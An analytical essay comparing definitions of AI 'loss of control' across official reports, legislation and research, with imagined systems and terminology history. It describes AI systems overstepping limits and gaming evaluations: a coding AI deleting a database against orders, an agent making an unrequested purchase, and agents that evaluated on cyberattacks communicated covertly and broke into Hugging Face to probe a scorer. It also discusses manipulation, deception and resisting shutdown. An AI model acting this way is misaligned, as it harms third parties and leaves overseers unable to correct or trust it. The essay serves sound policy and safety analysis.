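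If such proofs existed, the overseer's slowness would matter much less. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding these factors took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon. Similarly, an AI might take a second to find a proof that no person could have found, and a simple program that people understand could check it line by line.

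A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. The developers of the seL4 kernel could specify exactly what it should do because people had been building kernels for decades and knew what they wanted from one. Nobody has an exact specification of "does not harm people", so nobody can yet prove that an AI meets that requirement.

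## What counts as losing control

Governments want companies to prevent "loss of control" of AI, but first somebody has to specify what it is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. Other industries also use the term in different ways. In motoring, it can mean that a car swings away from the path its driver intended. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway reaction like the one at Chernobyl, or the loss of a licensed radioactive source. The reaction is out of control because of what it is doing, whereas a missing source is out of control even if it lies undisturbed. An AI could be out of control in either way, and official definitions mix the two.

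### The official wordings

Many writers start from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Stix and colleagues quote the January 2025 edition, which described scenarios where AI ends up "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path" to regaining it. That edition also defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or stop it when it misbehaves. This is a modest standard, because an overseer who watches her AI and can switch it off meets it even if the AI ignores all her other orders.

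The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, changed the second half of the definition, so that regaining control now has to be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose an AI has spread through the world's data centres, and people could stop it by shutting them all down for a month. This might not have counted in 2025, because the path to regaining control is clear, but it counts now because the shutdown would be extremely costly. Now suppose engineers spend a week not knowing how to stop an AI, then find that one simple command will do it. During that week they had no clear path, but regaining control was neither impossible nor very costly.

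*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording and bases its incident response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It also says that the wording limits loss of control to catastrophic and existential risks. The wording doesn't establish that limit, because it concerns how hard it is to regain control, not how much harm is done in the meantime. An AI that had copied itself onto a million private computers and did nothing there but play chess might be impossible to recall, yet it would do little damage.

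Other official texts put the emphasis elsewhere:

- The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the act doesn't define loss of control.
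- A report on emergency preparedness from RAND, an American research institute, describes situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".
- A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists seven kinds of behaviour, such as acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown. The last is behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

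The phrase "harmful to humanity" could apply to all seven items or only to the last. If it applies only to the last, a chatbot that breaks a rule against swearing counts as out of control.

| Definition | How much harm? | Must the loss be lasting? | Must the AI resist? | Does voluntary handover count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 | Not specified | There must be no clear way back | No | Yes, as "passive" loss |
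| Safety Report, 2026 | Not specified | Recovery must be extremely costly or impossible | Not by its wording, but the discussion covers only AIs that undermine control | It recognises "passive" loss but sets it aside |
| EU Code | A significant effect on the EU market, under its general rules on systemic risk | No | No | Only if people can't take the power back |
| Senate Bill 53 | Death or bodily injury | No | Not specified | Not specified |
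| RAND | Potentially catastrophic | No | No | Only if the consequences are unintended |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Harm to humanity, perhaps only for the last item | No | No, though resistance is one way to qualify | Not if the AI keeps to its instructions |

The last two columns matter most when nothing dramatic happens. Suppose a city lets an AI run its water supply and, after ten good years, dismisses the last engineer who could run it by hand. The AI has never disobeyed anyone, and the council could switch it off at any time, but the taps would run dry. Under the EU wording, the council still has the ability to shut the model down. Under the 2026 Safety Report's wording, it has arguably lost control, because regaining it would be extremely costly. Under the 2025 wording, the answer depends on whether training new engineers is a clear path to regaining control. Under the Senate bill, the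 council has not lost control.

The Safety Report would call this passive loss of control. In Uuk and colleagues' summary of that category, people delegate important decisions because they trust the AI or fear falling behind competitors, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The 2026 edition mentions passive loss in a footnote but concentrates on active loss, which it expects only if three conditions all hold. The AI must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The council's AI has the opportunity and possibly the capability. It has shown no sign of the propensity, but the council lost its alternatives anyway.

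### Putting a price on it

A definition of loss of control that covered every disobeyed instruction would be useless to an emergency service. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect loss of control, an AI policy practitioner calls the concept "poorly defined to date" and says it covers a very wide spectrum. A chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules technically counts. The paper therefore treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

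Stix and colleagues tried to say what the degrees are. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Twelve of these were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then proposed three grades:

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. It falls below about $1.4 billion in damage.
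- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the twelve scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The other four belong here.

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. They don't count Deviation, the category below the boundary, as loss of control, so the boundary determines both what the term covers and how serious a case is.

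Stix and colleagues consider two events that seem to meet the EU definition of loss of control. A coding AI deleted a company's database after people had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Nobody was reliably directing either system. But the EU Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market. Stix and colleagues conclude that the Code's drafters probably didn't mean to include a lost database or an unwanted purchase.

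That is a sensible reading of the Code, but the twelve scenarios give little support for the boundary itself. The cheapest of them would cost $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so they would fit a boundary of $5 billion or $20 billion just as well. People who write scenarios also tend to choose memorable ones, which may be the only reason the twelve include no small losses of control.

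The grades are meant to combine severity with persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the harm. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both. Their graph therefore can't show a case that is high on one scale and low on the other. The chess-playing AI on a million computers would do very little financial damage but be very hard to remove. Its dollar figure would make it a Deviation, a grade meant for harms that are easy to contain.

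We also can't learn much about what failed from the amount of damage. The same fault that deleted a database could shut down a hospital if the AI worked there instead, and the AI's relation to its operators would be identical. Stix and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they say that some Deviations may be early warnings. They also call loss of control a "creeping problem", because people may have lost it some time before any damage appears. The amount of damage is a good guide for someone deciding whether to call out the army, but an engineer needs a different measure to know whether her system is under control.

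The evidence review by Uuk and colleagues defines loss of control as a failure of implicit control, where an AI interprets orders sensibly, or of intention-based control, where it acts on what people meant. More plainly, control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system, regardless of how much harm results. Prediction is an odd requirement, though. The makers of a chess program can't predict its moves, because if they could, they would play as well as it does. They can still decide whom it plays and when it stops. The definition therefore depends mainly on the ability to steer.

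Uuk and colleagues exclude delegated control, where the AI acts on its own view of what people would approve of, because they say it raises separate safety problems. They also limit the subject to AIs that resist oversight and seek power without anyone intending it. They examined 19 experimental studies of eight properties that might make this possible, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-copying. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They found some evidence for most of the properties, but no study gave strong reason to think its results would hold in ordinary use outside the laboratory. The evidence for self-copying was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness, meaning an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned slightly against it.

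The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is already old. It also doesn't cover the city's water supply. If people lose control mainly by trusting AI too much, even perfect experiments on deception and self-copying would not reveal it.

### Setting goals and getting them

All these definitions concern people's control over AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this is the wrong place to start. They complain that people who write about losing control seldom say what would be lost, and they suggest that people mostly care about being able to do what they want. Someone could have control over AI and still be unable to do that.

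They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls faster-than-light travel, because it isn't attainable. A lottery winner has achieved something attainable but couldn't do it reliably. Most of us want the sun to rise every morning, and it does, but we don't control the sunrise because it would happen whatever we did.

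Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an "entity", which can be a person, a company, a research community or even an AI. Whatever the entity uses to achieve those goals is its "system". The two can overlap, as when a teacher is part of her own teaching method. Chin and colleagues then give four requirements for being in control, each of which can fail with or without AI.

| Requirement | What it involves | An ordinary failure | A failure involving AI |
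|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Choosing aims and changing them when circumstances change | A traveller refuses to leave a blocked road, misses his flight and loses the whole holiday | A recommender system draws someone into extremism, and he gives up the aims he had |
| A working control loop | Repeatedly sensing, deciding and acting | Ice blocks an airliner's speed sensors, and the crew lose control of the aircraft | People form their picture of the world from what an AI selects for them |
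| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | The firefighters' hose doesn't reach from the hydrant to the fire | Courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check |
| Goal alignment | Helpers and lesser aims serve the main aim | A delivery driver's plans for the day conflict with getting the parcels there on time | An airline's chatbot grants discounts that company policy forbids |

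The third requirement is Ashby's, with a useful addition. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only the second counts. An overseer who would never dare to press the off switch can shut down a model but won't. The EU wording, which refers to the "ability" to shut down a model, could easily credit her with control she will never exercise.

The requirements can also conflict. A delivery company that dictates every turn its drivers take keeps them aligned with its plans, but the drivers can't detour around a closed road. If it lets them choose their own routes, it gives up control of the driving and delivers more parcels. So people might sometimes gain control over what they care about by controlling an AI less closely. Chin and colleagues go further and suggest that humanity could stay in control of important things even without direct control over AI.

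The definition is so flexible that a household whose heating can't cope with a blizzard has lost some control, and so has a political party that can't afford as many advertisements as its rival. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that loss-of-control scenarios in their sense have existed for a long time. But a regulator who required companies to report every such case would soon receive many reports of ordinary setbacks. The four requirements are more useful for diagnosing what went wrong than for deciding whether to raise the alarm.

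Chin and colleagues say that an entity is in control if it sets only plausible goals and has the means to achieve them reliably. A prisoner could meet this definition by learning to want nothing except a walk round the yard and a library book, and he would then have more control than when he still aimed to go home. They would probably reply that he has lost the ability to set goals in one area of life, which they count as a partial loss of control. They also treat it as a failure if someone exchanges productive goals for worse ones. But then somebody has to judge which goals are worse, and it is hard to see how anyone could use the framework to judge that for the mayor whose AI briefings left her wanting trams.

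### Everything before anyone asks

A benevolent AI is a good test of these definitions, since the official ones are mostly about harm and disobedience. Imagine Ingrid wakes in a warm house to exactly the breakfast she would have chosen. Overnight the AI has cured an illness she didn't know she had, and her town has a new library that people were about to request. The AI would change course or shut down if anyone told it to, but nobody does.

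This would not count as a loss of control under any official definition, because people can still direct and stop the AI and nobody has come to harm. Chin and colleagues' definition seems to imply the opposite. They regard a goal achieved by doing nothing as a foregone conclusion, and Ingrid did nothing to get her breakfast. By their definition, she would have less control over breakfast than her grandmother, who had to light the stove.

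That can't be quite right, because the breakfast, unlike the sunrise, passes the counterfactual test. If Ingrid had wanted porridge, the AI would have made it, but the sun would have risen whatever anyone wanted.

Chin and colleagues could reach the same result by treating the AI as Ingrid's system. They allow goals that nobody has put into words, and a thermostat still serves its owner while she sleeps. The breakfast then isn't a foregone conclusion, because it depends on the work her system does for her. But they also allow an AI to be an entity with its own goals. If this AI has simply decided that Ingrid should have eggs, she gets a breakfast she likes only by luck. Both descriptions fit their framework, and only the counterfactual test can distinguish them.

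They have a stronger case about what might happen to Ingrid over time. Setting goals takes practice, and they think AI reduces people's control partly by letting skills decay. After the AI has anticipated her wants perfectly for twenty years, she may be unable to cook, which would matter a great deal if the AI stopped. She may also have forgotten how to find out what she wants when nobody has already supplied it. The AI would still do whatever she told it, so her control would be unchanged under the EU's definition.

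### Losing control that no AI gains

Chin and colleagues hold that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. When fake evidence swamps a court, the judges become less able to do justice, but no AI has begun to decide cases. Each program that produced the fakes may have done exactly what its user asked. Nobody has lost control over any AI, and none of the systems needs to be anywhere near superintelligent.

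The philosopher Adam Bales described three ways AI could disempower people, and Chin and colleagues relate them to their own account. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people, though for Pettit, having the power to interfere would be enough. In incapacitation, AI undermines people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

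The flooded court is a small case of incapacitation without domination or disenfranchisement. Ingrid's world could be a case of disenfranchisement alone. She gets more of what she wants than anyone in history, and nobody orders her around, but if the AI also decides which libraries to build and which diseases to cure first, it may be settling the future by itself. Whether this disenfranchises people depends on how closely its decisions follow what they want. An AI that locked everyone up would clearly dominate them, and would probably incapacitate and disenfranchise them too. Most official definitions fit that case much better than they fit the flooded court or Ingrid's world, which they describe badly.

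Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people might be disenfranchised without any AI trying to make it happen, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they depended on them. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes and fight its wars has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, that reason would weaken, and ordinary incentives could lead each institution away from what people want. Chin and colleagues quote Kulveit and colleagues' description of the result, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

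Humans could be disempowered even if every AI obeyed its owner. Each company could direct, modify and shut down its own models, so nobody would have lost control in the EU's sense. The Safety Report's definition wouldn't be met either, because no system would be operating "outside of anyone's control". But a company that switched off its AI would lose its customers to companies that didn't, so none would do it alone, and nobody would be able to switch them all off together. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain for their method. That is a fair reason, but it means that their three grades don't apply to one of the main ways humanity might lose control.

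### Whose control

The companies in that story have control and humanity doesn't, so the definitions have to specify who is supposed to be in charge. They differ on this, often implicitly.

The Safety Report defines loss of control as an AI operating outside "anyone's" control. If thieves stole an AI and it obeyed them, its developer would have lost control of it, but the case would not meet this definition. Neither would a dictator's AI that carried out his every order, even if his subjects could do nothing about it. The EU Code refers to "humans", which could mean the developer, the user or people in general. Uuk and colleagues explicitly take the developer's point of view. They add that being well aligned with its developer can make an AI less controllable by its users, because it may refuse what they ask.

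A government might want a fourth answer. Suppose ministers order a company to withdraw a model, and the company is able to do so but refuses. The company still controls the model, but the government doesn't. The government's problem is the old one of making companies obey the law, and no improvement in the AI would solve it.

Chin and colleagues include this relativity in their account, in which control always belongs to a particular entity and concerns a particular level of goal. A delivery company can control when its parcels arrive without controlling how its drivers change gear, and a driver can be in full command of his lorry while the company goes bankrupt. So nobody can answer whether "we" would lose control of a superintelligence without first specifying who "we" are and what we were trying to do. The official texts require less detail, and two officials using the same text could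 easily disagree about whether an event counted as a loss of control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how far the definitions diverge. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably been responsible, and it moved to contain them. The agents had been undergoing an evaluation of their skill at cyberattacks.

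METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The incident fits the EU Code's description of losing control. OpenAI was not reliably directing agents that attacked another company and communicated when they were meant to be isolated. The Code says "direct, modify, or shut down", so failing to direct the agents is enough, even if OpenAI could have shut them down at any time. It is much more doubtful that the break-in had the significant effect on the EU market that the Code requires of a systemic risk. The incident fits the Senate bill more easily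 because the agents were operating beyond their intended scope, but that may not be enough if every item on the bill's list has to be harmful to humanity.

It also fits the definition that Uuk and colleagues use, since the developer had failed to predict or steer the agents. It fits their narrower subject, AIs that seek power and resist correction, less well. Agents trying to work out how a test is marked seem closer to reward hacking, which is getting a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The case is borderline under RAND's definition. Oversight plainly failed to constrain the agents and the consequences were unintended, so whether it qualifies depends on whether those consequences were "potentially catastrophic".

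By the Safety Report's definitions, this was not a loss of control scenario. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it had a clear path to regaining control and took it. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in response, but that is far from "extremely costly or impossible". In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had said that current systems did not pose immediate loss of control risks. The break-in doesn't contradict that statement under the report's definitions, though a reader with the EU's wording in mind might well think it did.

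Stix and colleagues would class the incident as a Deviation unless the damage reached about $1.4 billion. Under the Californian act, it would count as a reportable loss of control only if it had killed or injured someone. Neither classification depends on how many agents took part or how long they went unnoticed.

The dates show a weakness in definitions that rely on an ability to stop the AI. OpenAI may have been able to switch its agents off throughout the attack, but it only identified them a week after the attack had ended, and until then it didn't know there was anything to switch off. Chin and colleagues would call this a failure of sensing, the first step in the control loop. They would add a failure of alignment, because what the agents were trying to find out did not serve the purpose of the test. They could also say that OpenAI lost control of one goal, measuring its agents' abilities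 without harming anyone outside the test, but kept control of the larger goal of deciding whether those agents went on running.

Their definition is also the only one of these that properly covers the Hugging Face case. The company had never directed the agents and could not shut them down, so it had no control over them to lose. For a few days in July, it did lose control over who could get into its own computers.

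## Whether to replace the word, and with what

In the Hugging Face case, "control" could mean OpenAI directing its agents, OpenAI switching them off, or Hugging Face keeping them out of its computers. A word with so many meanings is an obvious one to consider replacing. AI researchers have already replaced it once, but some of them later began using it again with a different meaning.

### From control to alignment and back

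In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano called his own research "AI control". The LessWrong page *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* still has the old title. In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, he asked for control techniques that would keep working as AI systems became more capable. He was mainly concerned with an AI's aims. In 2016 he described the problem as ensuring that AI systems "don't competently pursue the wrong thing", according to a history of the terms in the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*.

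The same history traces "AI alignment" to a November 2014 essay in which Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". Rob Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took up the word, and Christiano switched to it in 2017 after Bensinger objected to "control". The Alignment Forum, a new website for researchers, took its name in 2018, and in 2020 Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment". Russell, however, used "control" in the title of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

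"AI control" later came back into use with a new meaning, which was making sure that an AI doesn't have the option of causing a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, associates this sense with the organisation Redwood Research. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, contrasts it with alignment, which tries to prevent an AI's preferences from diverging from people's. So in 2016 "AI control" could mean giving an AI the right aims, and now it often means precautions in case the aims are wrong. Someone who read a 2016 post and a recent paper on "progress in AI control" might not realise that they were about different problems.

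Replacing "control" with "alignment" didn't remove the ambiguity, because "alignment" has also come to mean different things. *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes splitting it into "aimability" (getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends) and "goalcraft" (choosing goals that lead to good outcomes). An AI that helped a dictator find and arrest his critics could be perfectly aimable. In the discussion *Don't call it AI alignment*, one commenter defends "alignment" as a name for the technical work but admits that it conflicts with Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment".

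### Two arguments that change the meaning halfway

Ambiguity does the most harm when someone uses a word in one sense to establish a premise and in another to draw a conclusion. People sometimes reason that an AI is aligned, so it is controlled. Spelled out, the argument might go like this:

1. The AI is aligned, so its overseer gets what she wants from it.
2. Someone who gets what she wants from a thing controls it.
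3. Someone who controls a thing can stop it.
4. So the overseer can stop the AI.

The second step is true only if "control" means results match her wishes, and the third only if it means she can intervene. An AI that shares her present values might give her everything she wants and still refuse to stop.

The conclusion does hold if the AI wants whatever she wants, but then she can stop it only because its aims are right. A company that left out an off switch because of this argument would have no protection when it needed the switch most, which is when the AI's aims were wrong.

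Another argument says that a superintelligence can't be controlled, so it can't be safe:

1. If a superintelligence opposed people, they could not restrain it.
2. So nobody can control a superintelligence.
3. Anything that nobody can control is unsafe.
4. So a superintelligence is unsafe.

If control is the power to overcome resistance, the second step follows from the first, but the third is false. A patient under general anaesthetic can't restrain his surgeon, but he is usually safe, partly because she wants him to live. The third step is more plausible if "control" covers everything that might prevent harm, including the agent's own good motives. But then the second step no longer follows, because people who couldn't restrain a superintelligence might still have given it good motives.

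A related but better argument doesn't need the word "control". If nobody can restrain an AI, people can't correct a mistake about its motives after switching it on. Its makers therefore need very good evidence about its motives beforehand, though the argument doesn't show that the AI is unsafe.

### Five dimensions

One proposal is to keep "control" but treat it as a matter of degree on several scales. The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, lists five aspects of a person's control over something:

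- whether it aligns with, or tracks, her values, wishes or instructions
- how well she understands it
- whether she can monitor it
- whether she can intervene, and how precisely, easily and often
- whether she can change, update or stop it

Control can also be more or less direct. A driver controls a car's direction directly with the steering wheel, while a passenger controls it indirectly by asking the chauffeur to turn. People can raise an arm at will, but they can improve a bad mood only by doing things that tend to help, such as listening to jazz or running. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of her car in heavy rain and when she is tired, whereas a novice may keep it only in good weather.

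Nyholm adds that different people may hold different parts of control. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to set drug doses. The nurses monitor it, the supplier's engineers understand it and can update it, and a manager has the authority to withdraw it. Together they have a good deal of control. But if a nurse notices a dangerous dose at night while the manager is asleep, the nurse may be unable to stop the AI.

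This is more informative than asking whether the hospital controls its AI. It also covers more than Aguirre's five requirements, which leave out monitoring and any match between an AI's behaviour and people's wishes. But the first item on Nyholm's list combines sharing someone's wishes with tracking them as they change. Splitting these into two items would make it harder to argue from alignment to control.

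The list also doesn't cover where the overseer's wishes come from. She might score well on all five scales and still want only what her AI had persuaded her to want, unless understanding the AI includes understanding its effect on her.

### Control before, oversight after

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) narrow the meaning of "control" and use "oversight" for the rest. They are concerned with texts such as the EU AI Act, the risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, and the OECD's AI principles, which rely on human oversight or control. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. A company might claim human oversight because somebody reads a sample of its AI's decisions once a month, while the public assumes that somebody can stop a bad decision before it takes effect.

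The confusion is older than AI. Manheim and Homewood cite a review of research on company boards, which found that writers used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. The review defined control as the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself.

Manheim and Homewood adapt a framework for autonomous weapons to AI. It divides human involvement by time (before, during or after deployment) and by layer (the technology, the people and organisation operating it, or governance), which gives nine combinations. Control covers the four in which engineers or operators act before or during deployment, and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight covers the other five, in which someone reviews what has already happened or sets policy. Oversight mostly works by finding failures, repairing the damage and giving people reasons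 to do better.

A fuel injector works too fast for anyone to supervise each injection, so engineers control it by building in limits beforehand. An inquiry into why an engine caught fire, by contrast, is oversight. Oversight can also help prevent failures, as when testers attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses, but someone then has to use a control to fix them.

Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends on what counts as the system. Suppose a machine in a factory makes cups and an inspector throws away the cracked ones. She provides oversight if the system is the machine, because she acts after the cup is made, but she is part of the system's control if it is the whole factory, because she acts before any cup leaves. Manheim and Homewood accept this and ask managers to state which description they are using and how the arrangement achieves its purpose.

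The distinction is useful for a superintelligence because its two parts fail for different reasons. Real-time control fails if the AI acts before anyone can judge what it is doing, and control in advance fails if nobody can specify the limits. Oversight can still work in both cases, but only if people understand the AI well enough to notice a failure and are still able to respond afterward. A government that asked only for "oversight" of a superintelligence might learn exactly how a disaster happened without having been able to prevent it.

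Manheim and Homewood count training a language model to avoid harmful answers as control, because developers do it in advance. By this definition, giving an AI good values would also be control, even if nobody could stop the AI afterwards. Researchers who use "AI control" in its newer sense would say that these developers had relied on alignment and had no control.

### What an AI can do and what it wants

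Carlsmith separates an AI's options from its motivations. By safety, he means avoiding a takeover by AIs that seek power against their makers' intentions. Safety in this sense can come from an AI's options, its motivations, or both.

An AI that works for a bank might leave customers' money alone because it has no access to their accounts, or because it doesn't want the money. Or it might want the money a little, but judge that a small chance of success isn't worth the risk of being shut down. In that case it would try to steal if the security were worse or if it wanted the money more, so the bank's safety depends on both the AI's options and its motives.

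Using separate terms for limiting an AI's options and relying on its motives makes it possible to say what a safety claim depends on. If developers rely on limiting the AI's options, the claim needs checking again whenever the AI becomes more capable or gets access to something new. If they rely on its motives, the claim needs checking after any retraining. An inspector told only that "the AI is under control" wouldn't know which of these changes to look for.

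Iason Gabriel suggested to Carlsmith that "control" might be a better name than "safety" for what Carlsmith had in mind. Carlsmith thought Gabriel might be right, but noted that some readers would take "control" to mean only limits on an AI's options.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, draws a similar line between containment and alignment. According to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he called both "red lines" in an essay and told Bloomberg in December 2025 that this position was still "novel" in the industry. On 7 January 2026 he wrote on X that the two are not interchangeable. Containment means setting boundaries on an AI, restricting its agency and enforcing those constraints, while alignment means making it reflect human values and act in humanity's interests. He thinks containment has to come first because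 alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely".

The post also warned that "You can't steer something you can't control". If "control" means containment, this isn't always true, since a ship's captain steers through a crew who could easily overpower him. The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is* reports a more defensible version of the claim, that people can't *safely* guide a system they can't restrain. The captain would be in some danger if his crew turned against him, but ships usually reach port.

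Suleyman's rule of putting containment before alignment makes sense while containment is possible, because it protects people while they find out whether alignment has succeeded. The rule is harder to follow for a superintelligence that no one could contain, since it would mean not building one, however good the evidence of its alignment.

### Four imagined systems

Narrower terms include containment, corrigibility and intent alignment. Containment here means limits on what an AI can do, regardless of what it wants. Intent alignment is Christiano's sense of alignment, in which the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Non-obstruction is a more specialised term, based on comparing how well the overseer does with the AI running and with it shut down.

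- **The guardian** runs a country's farms and hospitals. It shares its overseer's present values and doesn't try to change them. Its makers deliberately built it without an off switch, and it would keep to those values if she changed her mind.
- **The courtier** carries out every order, including an order to stop. It also influences its overseer so that she usually orders what it prefers.
- **The prisoner** would harm people if it could. It runs on a sealed computer with a reliable power switch, and nobody reads anything it writes.
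- **The clerk** does exactly what the words of an order require. It has no hidden aims, and would stop or accept new instructions at once.

| | Guardian | Courtier | Prisoner | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it contained? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can the overseer stop it? | No | Yes, if she wants to | Yes | Yes |
| Is it corrigible? | No | No | No | Partly |
| Is it intent-aligned? | No, though it shares her present values | No | No | Only if it thinks she means her orders literally |
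| Does the outcome depend on her wishes? | No | On her wishes when she gives the order | Only in whether it runs | On her words |
| Did her wishes form without its interference? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| What does safety depend on? | Its values and judgement | What it leads her to want | The confinement | The wording of her orders |

The guardian gives its overseer what she wants without being under her control in most of the senses in the table. It isn't intent-aligned, because it aims at the things she values now, not at whatever she wants. Its makers exercised control in Manheim and Homewood's sense when they trained it. On Carlsmith's definition, there has been no loss of control, because people handed over power voluntarily and the guardian does what its designers intended. He allows for AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control, such as law-abiding AI citizens. The guardian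 could satisfy someone who wanted to avoid takeover, but not someone who wanted future generations to make their own decisions.

The courtier scores best when an inspector tests only for obedience, and it passes every test of its off switch. It still isn't corrigible, because Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility includes a ban on manipulating the people who might correct the AI. Nor is it intent-aligned, since it obeys its controller only because it has already influenced what she will ask for. Carlsmith lists manipulating users among the ways an AI can go rogue, so the courtier would count as rogue if its makers didn't intend the manipulation, even if it never disobeyed anyone.

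The prisoner's overseer has the power to prevent harm and almost nothing else. She can turn it off against its will, but that doesn't make it corrigible. She also can't get any useful work out of it. If her staff read its advice on cancer treatment, it would have a way to influence them, and the last three verdicts in its column could all change. The sealed prisoner is an extreme case of what Carlsmith calls "handling" the alignment problem without solving it, which means avoiding a takeover while being unable to use a superintelligent agent's main abilities safely.

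An overseer can get a disastrous result from the clerk, which is under explicit control, even if nothing is wrong with its motives. Nyholm mentions Russell's comparison with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The result depended on his wish in one sense, since he would have got silver if he had asked for silver. But he also wanted to stay alive, and his wish left that out. Midas would have had a smaller problem with the clerk, because he could have cancelled the order when he found he could not eat.

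The clerk is only partly corrigible. It accepts correction and doesn't manipulate anyone, but it wouldn't report that its off switch was broken unless an order required it to. Whether it is intent-aligned depends on why it is so literal. If it believes its overseer wants her words followed to the letter, it is trying to do what she wants and is intent-aligned, though it has misunderstood her. It isn't intent-aligned if it would follow her words to the letter even when it knew she meant something else.

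Each system needs a different repair. The guardian needs a way for people to stop or redirect it. The courtier needs to stop interfering with its overseer's judgement, and the clerk needs a better grasp of what its overseer means. More restrictions might keep the prisoner safely contained, but they would not make it helpful. All four repairs could correctly be called "improving control", but an engineer given only that phrase would not know which one to make.

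### Should anyone want control?

Most people who worry about controlling AI assume that control is good, at least for the controller. Nyholm questions this by comparing two kinds of control among people. Self-control is often good, and perhaps good in itself. The Stoics treated it as part of virtue, and Kant included it in a person's "inner worth". But controlling another adult is usually wrong in itself, and slavery is the extreme case.

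He therefore proposes a "new control problem", the question of when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good. If an AI pursues its user's goals, we can see it as an extension of her agency, so controlling it would be a form of self-control. He compares losing control of such an AI to getting drunk and losing control of a car. Organisations can have self-control in this sense too, as when a military unit keeps control of its AI weapons.

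Humanoid robots, which look and act like people, are a different case. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks that complete control over a humanoid robot would symbolise control over a human being, and that this symbolism is enough to make such control morally problematic. Losing control of the robot might also be dangerous, so its owners would face a dilemma. He advises against building humanoid robots without a strong reason. If people do build them, he suggests that they could control them in a way that signals their distaste for doing so.

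Another philosopher has replied that neither side of the comparison is quite right. Hardly anybody wants complete control, even over a person. A jealous husband may want to decide whom his wife meets without wanting to control her every movement. Complete control over an AI would also defeat the purpose of having one, because its user would have to make all its decisions. People want considerable control instead, and that isn't always wrong, even over another person. Teachers have it over pupils, generals over soldiers and employers over staff, within limits that depend on the role. An employer may check an employee's work but not choose her religion. The question is then whether someone who controls a humanoid robot is more like a possessive husband or a reasonable employer.

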